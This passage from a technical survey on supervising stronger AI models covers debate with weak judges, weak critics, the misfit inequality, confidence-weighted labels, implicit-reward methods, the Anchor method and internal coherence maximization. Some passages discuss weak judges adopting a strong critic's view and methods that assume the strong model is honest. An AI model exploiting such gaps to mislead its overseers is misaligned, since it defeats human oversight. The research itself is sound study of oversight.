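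*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied that second case with newer models and a different format. A proposer writes a solution and argues for it, then a critic agrees or disagrees and explains why. Neither has to defend a position it would not have chosen. The judge sees the task, the solution and the arguments, and labels the solution correct or incorrect. The paper compared this format with consultancy, in which the judge sees arguments only from the proposer.

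The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer the rule that turns one colored grid into another. The score was macro-F1, the average of the judge's F1 scores for its two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect". For each verdict, F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the judge's uses of that verdict that are right and R is the share of solutions that should get that verdict and do. If 70% of the solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 0.41.

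In the table, the gain is the difference in macro-F1 points between debate and consultancy. The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the problem itself in a sample of correct verdicts.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
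| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped a lot in three pairings and not at all in the other two. The first gain in the table depends partly on the wording of the judge's prompt, and fell to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified it. Where debate helped, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected about as many correct ones as before. This is useful in a reward model because a chatbot rewarded for wrong answers will learn to produce more of them.

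Elasky and colleagues explain the split with two conditions. The critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge has to check the critic's objections instead of summarizing them. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and neither held in the other two, so it is impossible to tell which one matters more. Five pairings are also too few to establish a rule.

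Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. When the researchers removed the later rounds, the judges in the successful pairings gave the same verdict 94 to 99% of the time. A single independent critique therefore seems to be about as useful for labeling as a whole debate, and it takes less computation.

In the successful pairings, judges that had read the critique scored within 3 points of the critic, so they seem to have largely adopted its view. A label produced this way is close to the strong model's own label, which is a problem if the judge was added because the strong model isn't trusted. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which covers the same three code pairings, reports the judge's recall separately by whether the critic was right. The Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. The other two judges also did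 much worse when the critic was wrong. Part of the drop probably comes from harder problems, on which both models would make more mistakes, but the figures are little evidence that weak judges can catch a strong critic's errors.

Elasky and colleagues measured only the quality of the labels and did not train a student on them. They say it is still an open hypothesis that their findings apply to tasks without a checkable answer.

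### Weak models as critics

In all of these experiments, the weak model makes the final decision. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) reversed the roles in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*. Their weak model suggests improvements to the strong model's answer, and the strong model decides how to use them. The critic doesn't have to be able to produce the right answer. It may be enough to point out that the reasoning skips a case or that the answer ignores part of the request, much as a user can often tell that something is missing without being able to supply it.

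They first tried this without any training. The strong model answered, the weak model commented, and the strong model revised. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, this raised the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 model from 61.6% to 72.1%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, accuracy rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%. On 60 problems from a mathematics competition, a Qwen model went from 71.7% to 75.0%, a gain of two problems.

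It is unclear how much of this gain came from the content of the critiques. The comparison model answered only once, so part of the gain could come from having a second try. In one of the paper's tests, the researchers reused a deliberately bad critique, where possible one that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one, and counted a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. On IFEval, the strong model solved 77.8% of problems alone, 90.8% with ordinary critiques and 88.0% with the bad one. More than three quarters of the gain remained with the bad critique, which suggests that part of it came from the second try. On GPQA Diamond, the bad critique removed the gain entirely (83.8% alone, 90.4% with ordinary critiques, 83.3% with the bad one), so the quality of the critique does seem to matter on hard questions.

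Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to work without the critic, using a method they call on-policy critique distillation. Each pass through the data has five steps.

1. The strong model writes eight answers to each question.
2. The weak model writes a critique f of each answer y.
3. The strong model revises each answer with the critique in view.
4. The method keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful according to a rubric.
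5. The strong model, without seeing the critique, trains to predict the same next words as a frozen copy of itself that does see it.

The loss in the last step is the sum over the words of the original answer of

KL( π(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π(· | x, f, y₍<t₎) ),

averaged over the critiques that passed the filter. Here x is the question, y₍<t₎ is the part of the answer before position t, and π gives the model's probabilities for the next word. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart. The teacher and the student are the same model, and they differ only in whether they have read the critique. The next pass starts with fresh answers from the updated model, so the critic always comments on the mistakes that the model currently makes.

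On IFEval, average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. The science result is weaker. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 129 questions improved from 38.2% to 42.7% on 121 other questions after six passes, but fell to 39.3% after ten. Picking the sixth pass requires the correct answers to the test questions, which is the kind of early stopping that Burns and colleagues called cheating.

The main obstacle to using this method on preferences is step 4, which decides which critiques to keep by checking whether the revised answer is correct. This requires a known correct answer or a program that can test answers. Jin and colleagues present weak critics as a solution for tasks without reliable labels, but their training procedure uses such labels, and none of their experiments omits the check. In open-ended chat, only the rubric would remain. A reward model could judge whether a revision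 was an improvement, but it would have to be reliable, and weak supervision has so far failed to produce a reliable reward model.

Jin and colleagues tested how well a strong model answers, not how well it judges, and they did not train a reward model. Weak critiques may still be useful for reward modeling in some other form. For example, Anthropic's researchers used critic training as a baseline in their automated search for weak-to-strong methods.

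### From right answers to preferences

The argument for using debate on preferences is that people often prefer the wrong answer because they have missed a flaw in it. A chatbot's code may look clean but fail on an empty list, or a confident summary may contain an invented fact. An opponent with a reason to find the flaw will often find it, and the judge then only has to confirm it. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier studies in which model-written critiques helped people find mistakes in summaries and code, although the models also made up some problems. When a preference depends on a hidden error, the question has a right answer, so the results on code should carry over reasonably well.

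Many preferences don't depend on a claim that a debater could refute. In *Strong Empowered and Aligned Weak Mastered Annotation for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who asks a chatbot what it thinks of current immigration policies. One answer politely declines to take a position and offers information, while the other calls the policies unfair. One debater could truthfully say that the second answer is more direct, and its opponent could truthfully say that the first is more neutral. The label depends on how much people care about neutrality in this situation, which the judge has to know already.

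When neither side can prove its point, the judge is more likely to go by how convincing an argument sounds. Language model judges are known to favor longer text, so a debater could win by writing more. The supervisor that accepted hydrogen was swayed by an irrelevant argument even though the question had a clear answer.

The critic must outperform the judge, which is also harder to achieve on preference data. In the successful pairings of Elasky and colleagues, the critic knew much more than the judge. On the helpfulness datasets of Le and colleagues, the gap between supervisor and ceiling was only a few points, so even a judge that learned everything the strong model knew would have gained little.

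In reply to a reviewer, Li and colleagues briefly compared their own method directly with debate, measuring the accuracy of the labels on six preference datasets. Debate averaged 50.5%, no better than guessing, and ranged from 46.7% to 55.5%. When the strong model reasoned about the pair step by step and the weak model then chose, the average was 57.2%. Their own method reached 66.3%.

In that method, the strong model has a list of 11 principles, such as objectivity, privacy and logic. It picks the one that seems most relevant to the pair, writes out its reasoning, and adds more principles as long as they make it more certain which answer is better. It measures certainty as 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the probability it gives to the first answer. This is 0 for an even split and 0.53 for a split of 90 to 10. The weak model reads the resulting text and chooses the label.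 Li and colleagues say this leaves the weak model in control, but the strong model's confidence determines which reasoning the weak model reads. If the strong model is confidently wrong, the weak model will read an argument for the wrong answer and no rebuttal. One reviewer objected that the method assumes the strong model is honestly trying to follow the principles, whereas researchers designed debate for models that might not be.

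The 50.5% is evidence against debate on preferences, but not strong evidence. It comes from a short reply to reviewers, and Li and colleagues had no particular reason to tune debate, since it was the competing method. Their strong model was also a base model, like the debaters Sang and colleagues used, and small judges have done badly with debates on factual questions too. Sang and colleagues suspected that debate would do better on subjective questions, and the result does count against that. RewardBench would allow a cleaner test because it has both coding pairs and ordinary chat pairs. If debate works mainly by exposing errors, it should help much more on the coding pairs.

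## Experiments that train directly on weak preference labels

Ensembles and debate are meant to give the student better labels. Other experiments leave the weak labels uncorrected and change how the student learns from them. Most of these experiments use open preference data to train a chatbot. Only Le and colleagues trained strong reward models and measured their accuracy.

### How disagreement can become improvement

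A student can improve on its supervisor only by disagreeing with it. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions the improvement is at least as large as the disagreement. Let f* be the correct scores, f_w the supervisor's scores and f_s the student's, and let d be the average squared difference between two sets of scores. Then

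d(f_s, f*) ≤ d(f_w, f*) − d(f_s, f_w).

The left side is the student's error, and the right side is the supervisor's error minus the misfit, the amount by which the student fails to fit the weak labels.

Suppose two answers deserve scores of 4 and 2, but the supervisor gives both a 5. The supervisor's average squared error is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. Suppose also that the strong model already represents the first answer as twice as good as the second, and that fine-tuning can change only the scale, so the student's scores must be 2a and a for some number a. The closest it can get to 5 and 5 is 6 and 3. The misfit, or average squared difference from the supervisor's scores, is then (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5. The student's error against the correct scores is (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, which equals the supervisor's error minus the misfit. The student has half the supervisor's error and ranks the two answers correctly, even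 though it was trained on wrong labels.

The proof is geometric. Training picks the point closest to the supervisor's scores from the set of all scores the student could learn to give. If that set is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of any two of its members, the lines from the student to the supervisor and from the student to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. The inequality then follows from the Pythagorean theorem. The proof also requires the truth to lie inside the set. If it lies slightly outside, at a squared distance of ε, the guarantee weakens by a term of order √ε.

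Disagreement does not always help, though. When Charikar and colleagues had the better model supervise the worse one, the misfit matched the accuracy the student lost.

Reward models only partly meet these conditions. If training changes only the last layer, the scores are a linear function of fixed features, and the set is convex. But the standard loss for reward models converts score differences into probabilities rather than taking the squared error of the scores, and a single output layer generally cannot produce the average of two such probability functions. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the inequality to classification, but only for an unusual training procedure in which the student averages the probabilities from many output layers (100 in the experiments) and minimizes the KL divergence in the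 reverse of the usual direction. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also extends the proof to KL divergence, again assuming convexity.

Even then, the guarantee applies only to the loss, not the accuracy. On four language datasets, Mulgund and Pabbaraju found that the student's loss was always lower than the supervisor's, but by less than the misfit. They attribute much of the shortfall to the strong model being unable to represent the truth exactly. They left out Anthropic's preference data because earlier results on it were so noisy that no model seemed to beat random guessing.

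Researchers also usually train more than the last layer of a reward model, which changes the features, so the set is no longer convex. In small simulations, Charikar and colleagues found that the gain still increased with the misfit for three non-convex sets. The inequality may therefore be a reasonable rule of thumb for reward models, but it doesn't guarantee that a student will outperform its supervisor.

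### Weighting labels by confidence

One simple change is to make the student pay less attention to labels the supervisor is unsure about. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained a small reward model on 30% of a preference dataset and let it label the rest. They then trained a larger chatbot on those labels with DPO and two of its variants, multiplying the loss on each pair by

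C = 2σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) − 1,

where r is the small model's score and y⁺ is the answer it scored higher. A pair with a lead of 2 points gets a weight of 0.76, and a pair with a lead of 0.2 gets 0.10, so close calls hardly count.

An existing reward model scored each chatbot's answers and those of the same model before preference training. Across 18 comparisons with students of 13 and 14 billion parameters, the trained chatbot's answer scored higher an average of 69.1% of the time with weighting and 65.7% without it. Training on the datasets' original labels gave 65.8%.

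The weak labels' advantage over the original labels is surprising because the small models agreed with the human labels on only 63 to 69% of pairs in Anthropic's data. This may be partly because human labels are noisy and weighting removes the most doubtful pairs. But the measure may also favor the weak labels. Before preference training, each chatbot learned to imitate the preferred answers, which the small model picked in one condition and the original annotators picked in the other. If each chatbot's opponent was its own version from before preference training, as the definition suggests, the chatbots trained on weak labels may have faced weaker opponents. The advantage of weighted over unweighted weak labels is more convincing because both conditions used the small model's choices throughout, although each result comes from a single run.

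Weighting labels by confidence has the same limit as filtering out inconsistent labels. A supervisor that favors longer answers may be most confident when one answer is much longer, so those pairs would get the most weight.

### Implicit reward

Two other methods take the training signal from how preference training changed a weak chatbot. They rely on a result behind DPO. In RLHF, the chatbot tries to earn a high reward without moving too far from its starting point, π_ref, and a number β sets the penalty for moving. For a given reward r, the best possible chatbot is

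π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers. The remaining term, the implicit reward, is β times the log of the ratio of the tuned model's probability for the answer to the untuned model's. A tuned chatbot and its untuned version can therefore serve together as a reward model. Suppose tuning made answer A four times as likely and answer B half as likely. With β = 1, their implicit rewards are log 4 = 1.39 and log 0.5 = −0.69. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives an 89% probability that A is preferred to B.

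Zhu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, a method first published in October 2024, train a strong chatbot to change in the same way as a weak one did. The loss is the average over prompts and answers of

(1/|y|) · (γ log(π_s(y | x) / π_s,ref(y | x)) − log(π_w(y | x) / π_w,ref(y | x)))²,

where s and w stand for strong and weak and |y| is the length of the answer. If γ is 1, the strong model should change each answer's probability by the same factor as the weak model did. If γ is 0.5, an answer that became twice as likely for the weak model should become four times as likely for the strong one. Values below 1 worked best. The method needs only one answer per prompt, since the weak model's change supplies the preference.

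The weak model was a Qwen2 chatbot with 1.5 billion parameters, tuned with DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset whose preference labels come from GPT-4's ratings. The strong model had 7 billion parameters. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares a chatbot's answers with those of a reference model, the strong model's win rate rose from 39.7% to 49.6%. On AlpacaEval 2, a similar test that corrects for answer length, it rose from 30.7% to 47.0%. Running DPO directly on the strong model with the same data gave an Arena-Hard win rate of 39.3%. Using a weak model with half a billion parameters, which had not improved under DPO, still raised the strong model's Arena-Hard win rate to 45.0%. Zhu and colleagues say they cannot explain why the strong model improves more than the weak one.

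*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026), which dates from October 2025 and was last revised in July 2026, uses the log-ratio to write better training answers. The weak models choose each token y_t by the score

(1 − α) log(π_w(y_t) / π_w,ref(y_t)) + α log π_w(y_t),

with all probabilities depending on the prompt and the answer so far. With α = 1 this is ordinary text generation by the tuned weak model. Smaller values favor tokens that tuning made more likely, and values between 0.3 and 0.5 worked best. The method excludes any token that the tuned model considers much less likely than its top choice, since such tokens rarely make sense. The strong model first learns to imitate these answers. It then trains with DPO, with the weak models' answer as the preferred one and its own answer to the same prompt as the rejected one.

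The students were a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and a Llama 3 model with 8 billion, and the weak models had 3 billion. The table gives the average of four win rates, two from AlpacaEval 2 and two from Arena-Hard.

| Training of the strong chatbot | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 26.5 |
| Imitating the tuned weak model | 35.9 | 27.2 |
| Weak-to-strong preference optimization | 25.6 | 18.1 |
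| Contrastive method, imitation only | 48.0 | 36.7 |
| Contrastive method, imitation and DPO | 52.7 | 41.6 |

The contrastive method gained 17.5 and 15.1 points. Weak-to-strong preference optimization, which had gained about 10 points on Arena-Hard in its original paper, made both students worse than they were before training. The two experiments used different models and tuned the weak chatbot differently, and researchers rarely tune a competing method as carefully as their own. Still, the original gain did not carry over to a fairly similar setting.

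Neither study measured reward model accuracy, so neither shows progress on the gap that Burns and colleagues found. A chatbot can get better at writing answers without getting better at judging them. The researchers could have tested this on preference pairs, since each trained chatbot has an implicit reward. Afzali and colleagues ran a similar test on small models. Those trained with DPO picked the human-preferred answer in only 51 to 57% of pairs, compared with 63 to 69% for the same models trained as ordinary reward models. However, they seem to have compared the answers' probabilities without dividing by the untuned model's, which favors short answers and may understate the implicit reward's accuracy.

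### Reward models on unfamiliar datasets

Le and colleagues trained reward models on weak labels from one dataset and tested them on others. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 1.7 billion supplied the weak labels, and the models trained on them had 8 billion parameters and came from the same two families. Three datasets were about helpfulness (Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three about harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL).

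The researchers ran the usual weak-to-strong experiment on each dataset separately. They tested every model on its own dataset and, without further training, on the other two in the same category. Datasets within a category can differ widely. Preferred answers average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 but only 56 in Anthropic Helpful, and the labels come from different kinds of annotators.

The study uses three measures besides PGR:

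- Weak-to-strong raw gain is the student's accuracy minus the supervisor's on the dataset they were trained on.
- Absolute out-of-distribution gain is the same difference on another dataset.
- Net transfer score is the gain on the other dataset minus any loss on the original one. A student that gains 10 points elsewhere but falls 16 points below its supervisor on the original dataset has a net transfer score of −6.

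In the table, the supervisor and ceiling columns show accuracy in percent on the training dataset. The other columns show the student's gain over its supervisor in percentage points. Gains on the two unfamiliar datasets are averaged. "Plain" means ordinary training on the weak labels, and "Anchor" is the researchers' own method.

| Family, training dataset | Supervisor | Ceiling | Same dataset, plain | Same dataset, Anchor | Other datasets, plain | Other datasets, Anchor |
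|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | 74.0 | 79.3 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 8.1 |
| Llama, Anthropic Helpful | 69.5 | 72.6 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 74.9 | 77.3 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| Llama, Anthropic Harmless | 70.0 | 72.5 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Llama, PKU-SafeRLHF | 85.9 | 89.3 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Llama, RAIL | 89.2 | 91.1 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
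| Qwen, HelpSteer3 | 75.7 | 79.2 | −3.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Qwen, Anthropic Helpful | 71.1 | 71.3 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 5.4 | 7.3 |
| Qwen, UltraFeedback | 77.0 | 77.4 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Qwen, Anthropic Harmless | 71.8 | 72.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Qwen, PKU-SafeRLHF | 88.0 | 88.1 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Qwen, RAIL | 89.3 | 92.0 | −0.5 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 1.9 |

With plain training, three of the Qwen students did worse than their supervisors on the training dataset, so the misfit inequality either does not apply to these models or does not carry over to accuracy. The extra loss term for confident predictions, which helped a lot on language tasks in 2023, did not help on average. It left students 1.6 points below the ceiling on the training dataset, compared with 1.0 for plain training.

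Le and colleagues conclude that success on the training dataset can hide failure elsewhere, and the accuracies support this. The Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 was right on 75.7% of pairs from that dataset but only 54.4% of pairs from Anthropic Helpful. Its supervisor also did badly on Anthropic Helpful, at 53.0%. Accuracy often fell sharply on unfamiliar datasets, but across all the experiments plain students still beat their supervisors there by 2.4 points, compared with 1.2 points on the training dataset.

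Weak labels caused only a small part of that fall. On unfamiliar datasets, plain students were on average 6.4 points less accurate than a strong model trained on that dataset's own correct labels. A strong model trained on correct labels from the original dataset was 5.2 points behind, so weak supervision accounted for only 1.2 of the 6.4 points. Reward models trained on human labels from a single source would lose accuracy on unfamiliar datasets in much the same way.

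### Anchor

Le and colleagues suspected that training on weak labels pulls the student toward features of the source dataset and damages more general features from pretraining. Their method, Anchor, penalizes this. It keeps a frozen copy of the original strong model and adds a term to the loss for each pair:

L = L_weak + λ · (D(x, y_A) + D(x, y_B)).

L_weak is the ordinary loss on the weak label. D is the average squared difference between the student's final-layer hidden states and the frozen copy's, computed over only the answer's tokens. Hidden states are the lists of numbers a model computes for each token. The researchers set λ to 0.0001 after a small search on HelpSteer3 and kept it for every other experiment. Training took about 14% longer, and the finished reward model doesn't need the frozen copy.

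The paper's evidence for this explanation comes from Llama models trained on HelpSteer3. Plain training moved the hidden states away from the original model's, mostly in the middle and final layers, and Anchor generally reduced this movement. A stronger penalty reduced it further but made the reward model less accurate, so some movement is necessary.

The other evidence comes from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the frozen hidden states with correct HelpSteer3 labels. After plain training, the probe was right on 71.1% of pairs in HelpSteer3 and 55.1% in Anthropic Helpful, compared with 75.2% and 60.0% after Anchor. Plain training left less usable information about preferences in the hidden states than Anchor did. But the difference was almost as large on HelpSteer3 as on the unfamiliar Anthropic Helpful, which would be surprising if the student had simply traded general features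 for ones specific to HelpSteer3. The researchers do not claim that this drift is the only cause of poor transfer, since the datasets differ in many ways.

Anchor raised the average gain over the supervisor from 1.2 to 2.3 points on the training dataset and from 2.4 to 3.4 on the others. These averages are approximate because seven of the 36 gains reported for Anchor differ, by up to 0.9 points, from the gains calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

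On the training datasets, Anchor students were on average 0.1 points more accurate than the ceiling, so they recovered essentially the whole gap. The gap averaged only 2.2 points, so this is less of an improvement on the 10% recovered in 2023 than it seems. Anchor might also have improved the ceiling models, which were trained without it.

Simpler ways of limiting how much training changes the model had part of the same effect. For the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3, stopping early raised the gain on that dataset from 1.7 to 2.5 points and the gain on Anthropic Helpful from 1.5 to 3.8. Anchor's gains were 3.6 and 8.2. The improvement from stopping early is consistent with the overfitting to weak labels that Burns and colleagues saw. Penalizing changes to the model's weights did better than Anchor on UltraFeedback (9.0 against 7.9) but worse on the other two datasets.

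The researchers also used the Llama reward models to pick the best of four answers to UltraFeedback prompts, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Anchor raised the success rate from 53.6% to 55.5% for the model trained on UltraFeedback, and from 45.2% to 48.9% for the one trained on HelpSteer3. The researchers did not use any of the reward models to train a chatbot.

Anchor failed in one case that no choice of λ or layer could fix. The Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 was right on only 56.8% of pairs in Anthropic Helpful, below both its supervisor and the plain student, which each scored 59.4%. The strong model trained on correct HelpSteer3 labels scored 58.4%, so better labels of the same kind would not have solved the problem. The same Qwen model reached 67.6% with the method of Li and colleagues, which uses the strong model's own reasoning about each pair to help determine the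 label. The model evidently contained information about these preferences that training on HelpSteer3 could not bring out. But that method was not a general solution, because the same student fell to 64.2% on HelpSteer3 itself, and on average the method transferred worse than plain training.

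## Internal coherence maximization on benchmark tasks

The methods described so far all start with labels from a weak supervisor and rely on the strong model already understanding the task. If it does, it may not need those labels. In label-free elicitation, which papers call unsupervised elicitation, the model labels the data itself and then trains on its own labels. The difficulty is telling a good set of labels from a bad one without correct labels to compare them with. Internal coherence maximization (ICM), which Wen and colleagues published in June 2025 and revised in January 2026, looks for labels that fit together.

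### Contrast-consistent search

An earlier method used a simpler kind of coherence. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS). They took yes-no questions, wrote out each one with the answer "Yes" and again with the answer "No", and recorded the model's hidden states for both versions. They then trained a small linear probe to turn each hidden state into a probability that the statement is true. If p⁺ is the probability for "Yes" and p⁻ the probability for "No", the loss on a question is

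(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second pushes the smaller probability toward zero, so the probe can't assign 50% to everything. Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. The same models scored 67.2% when prompted directly, and a probe trained on correct labels scored 83.7%, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap. One weakness is that a probe could satisfy the loss equally well by tracking something other than truth, such as which answer most people would give. The loss also doesn't determine which of the two groups of statements is true, so the researchers used whichever interpretation gave the higher accuracy.

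### Mutual predictability and logical consistency

ICM works with prompts instead of hidden states. Each item in the dataset is a claim that a base model labels True or False. For preference data, the claim is that response A is more helpful and harmless than response B. In one example from Alpaca, a user asks for a medium-level sudoku puzzle. Response A says that a puzzle is attached, and response B explains how a sudoku grid works. Each pair appears twice, once with the claim that A is better and once with the claim that B is better. The trained model therefore compares two answers, whereas the reward models described earlier score each answer separately.

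The first part of ICM's objective is mutual predictability. The method hides one label, shows the base model all the other claims with their labels, and records the probability that the model assigns to the hidden label. It does this for every label and adds up the logarithms:

P(D) = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labeled examples),

where D is the labeled dataset, xᵢ is a claim and yᵢ its label. A logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so the best possible value is zero. P(D) is high when the labels follow a rule that the model can pick up from examples and apply to a new one. Random labels follow no such rule. Labels that mark the more helpful answer do, provided the model has a concept of helpfulness and recognizes it in the examples.

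The second part, I(D), counts contradictions. The rules are simple. Two different answers to the same question cannot both be right, and if A is better than B, then B is not better than A. The full score is

U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D),

where α sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions. Wen and colleagues always started with α = 50 and sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30 when the search was rejecting too many labels. They made this choice by looking at the speed of the search on the training data, so it did not require any correct labels.

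### Why the score is not enough

A small example shows how the score behaves. Suppose one prompt has answers A and B, another has answers C and D, and A and C are clearly better. The four claims to label are that A beats B, B beats A, C beats D, and D beats C. The table compares four ways of labeling them with α = 50. The probabilities are invented, and for simplicity all four labels in a row have the same probability.

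| Labels | Probability of each label | α·P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct for both pairs | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| Reversed for both pairs | 0.70 | −71.3 | 0 | −71.3 |
| Correct for one pair, reversed for the other | 0.50 | −138.6 | 0 | −138.6 |
| True for all four claims | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

Mixed labels score worst because the two pairs follow opposite rules, so neither helps the model predict the other. Labels that are reversed throughout follow a single rule, but in that rule "True" marks the worse answer. This should be harder for a base model to apply, because its training text contains many ordinary uses of the word "true". This gives ICM a way to distinguish a rule from its opposite, which the CCS loss lacks.

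The last row labels every claim True, which is useless but very easy to predict. The formula counts each of its two contradictions twice because it goes through the claims in both orders, but this labeling still scores −14, higher than the correct labels at −21. In this example, the correct labels would score higher only if α were below 18.5, which is lower than any value Wen and colleagues used. In practice, many contradictions also remained when they simply maximized the score, so ICM repairs contradictions directly during the search.

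### The search

With N claims there are 2^N possible sets of labels, far too many to check. ICM builds up a labeled set gradually.

1. Choose eight examples, label them at random, and repair any contradictions.
2. Choose another example. It can be one that already has a label, so that the search can correct earlier mistakes. Unlabeled examples that are logically related to labeled ones are much more likely to come up, for instance by a factor of 100.
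3. Show the base model all the other labeled examples, and give the new one the label that the model considers more probable.
4. If the new label contradicts an existing one, try all the consistent ways of labeling the two claims and choose the one with the highest score.
5. Compare the new score with the old one. If it has risen, keep the change. If not, keep it with probability exp(Δ/T), where Δ is the change in the score and T is a "temperature" that falls as the search goes on.

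The rule in the last step comes from simulated annealing, a standard technique for searches of this kind. The temperature at iteration n is 10 / (1 + 0.99 log n), with a minimum of 0.01. A change that lowers the score by 5 points has a 61% chance of being kept at the first iteration, 6% at the hundredth and 2% at the thousandth. Accepting such changes early lets the search move away from a bad starting point.

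The rule also affects which labels are accepted. Each new label adds a zero or negative term to P(D), so the score falls unless the new label makes the existing ones easier to predict. With α = 50, a new label that the model predicts with 90% probability lowers the score by 5.3 points. If there are already 100 labels, raising the probability of each from 0.800 to 0.801 adds 6.2 points, which more than offsets that loss. A label is therefore likely to be accepted if it makes the others even slightly easier to predict.

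ICM can correct early labeling mistakes because it repairs contradictions before comparing scores. Suppose an early random label marks the worse answer as better. When the opposite claim comes up, the model may correctly label it True, which contradicts the old label. If ICM computed the score first, it might reject the new label because of the contradiction instead of correcting the old one.

ICM starts with eight labels, which are enough to show the model the task's format and few enough for later labels to outweigh the wrong ones. With no initial labels, the model has no examples of the task, and its accuracy is close to chance. If ICM starts by labeling the whole dataset, either at random or with the model's unaided guesses, the search often gets stuck near those bad labels.

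The search averaged 2.0 iterations per example on Alpaca and 3.9 on math problems. But each iteration takes a lot of compute, because calculating the score requires a new prediction for every label in the set. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues point out in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that the total compute therefore grows with the square of the number of examples. The examples also have to fit into the model's context window together, which rules out long inputs.

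After the search, the researchers either fine-tuned the base model on the labels or put them into a prompt as examples.

### Results on tasks with an answer key

Wen and colleagues tested ICM mainly on Llama 3 base models, using the 8-billion-parameter model for math and the 70-billion-parameter model for the other tasks. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the model had to judge whether a proposed solution was correct. On TruthfulQA, it had to judge answers to questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. The table gives percent accuracy on new examples.

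| Task | Training examples | Test examples | Base model asked directly | Trained on ICM labels | Trained on golden labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2,560 | 2,971 | 48 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 2,560 | 1,000 | 60 | 90.9 | 92.0 |

On both tasks, ICM came within 1.1 points of training on golden labels. The sampling error on each figure is a little under a point, so the difference is barely distinguishable from chance. ICM also did much better than the commercial chat versions of the models, which had been trained extensively on human feedback but were prompted without examples.

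The researchers write that they were at first very skeptical because the results seemed too good to be true. They repeated the experiment on other datasets and on a copy of the data with all labels removed. One of them also reproduced the findings with separate code on a different base model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. These checks make it unlikely that they accidentally trained on the correct labels.

The TruthfulQA experiment had a subtler leak, however. ICM looks for contradictions using rules about which answers to a question are compatible. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the code took these rules from the answer key. Two answers to the same question had to get the same label if both were right or both were wrong, and different labels otherwise. For example, London, Rome and Moscow are all wrong answers to a question about the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host the national government.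 ICM wasn't told that they were wrong, but the rules required them to have the same label, so if the model was confident about one, the labels for the other two followed. The 90.9% result was therefore not entirely label-free. The leak probably doesn't explain most of it, because Wen and colleagues found that accuracy fell only moderately when they removed the consistency rules on this dataset.

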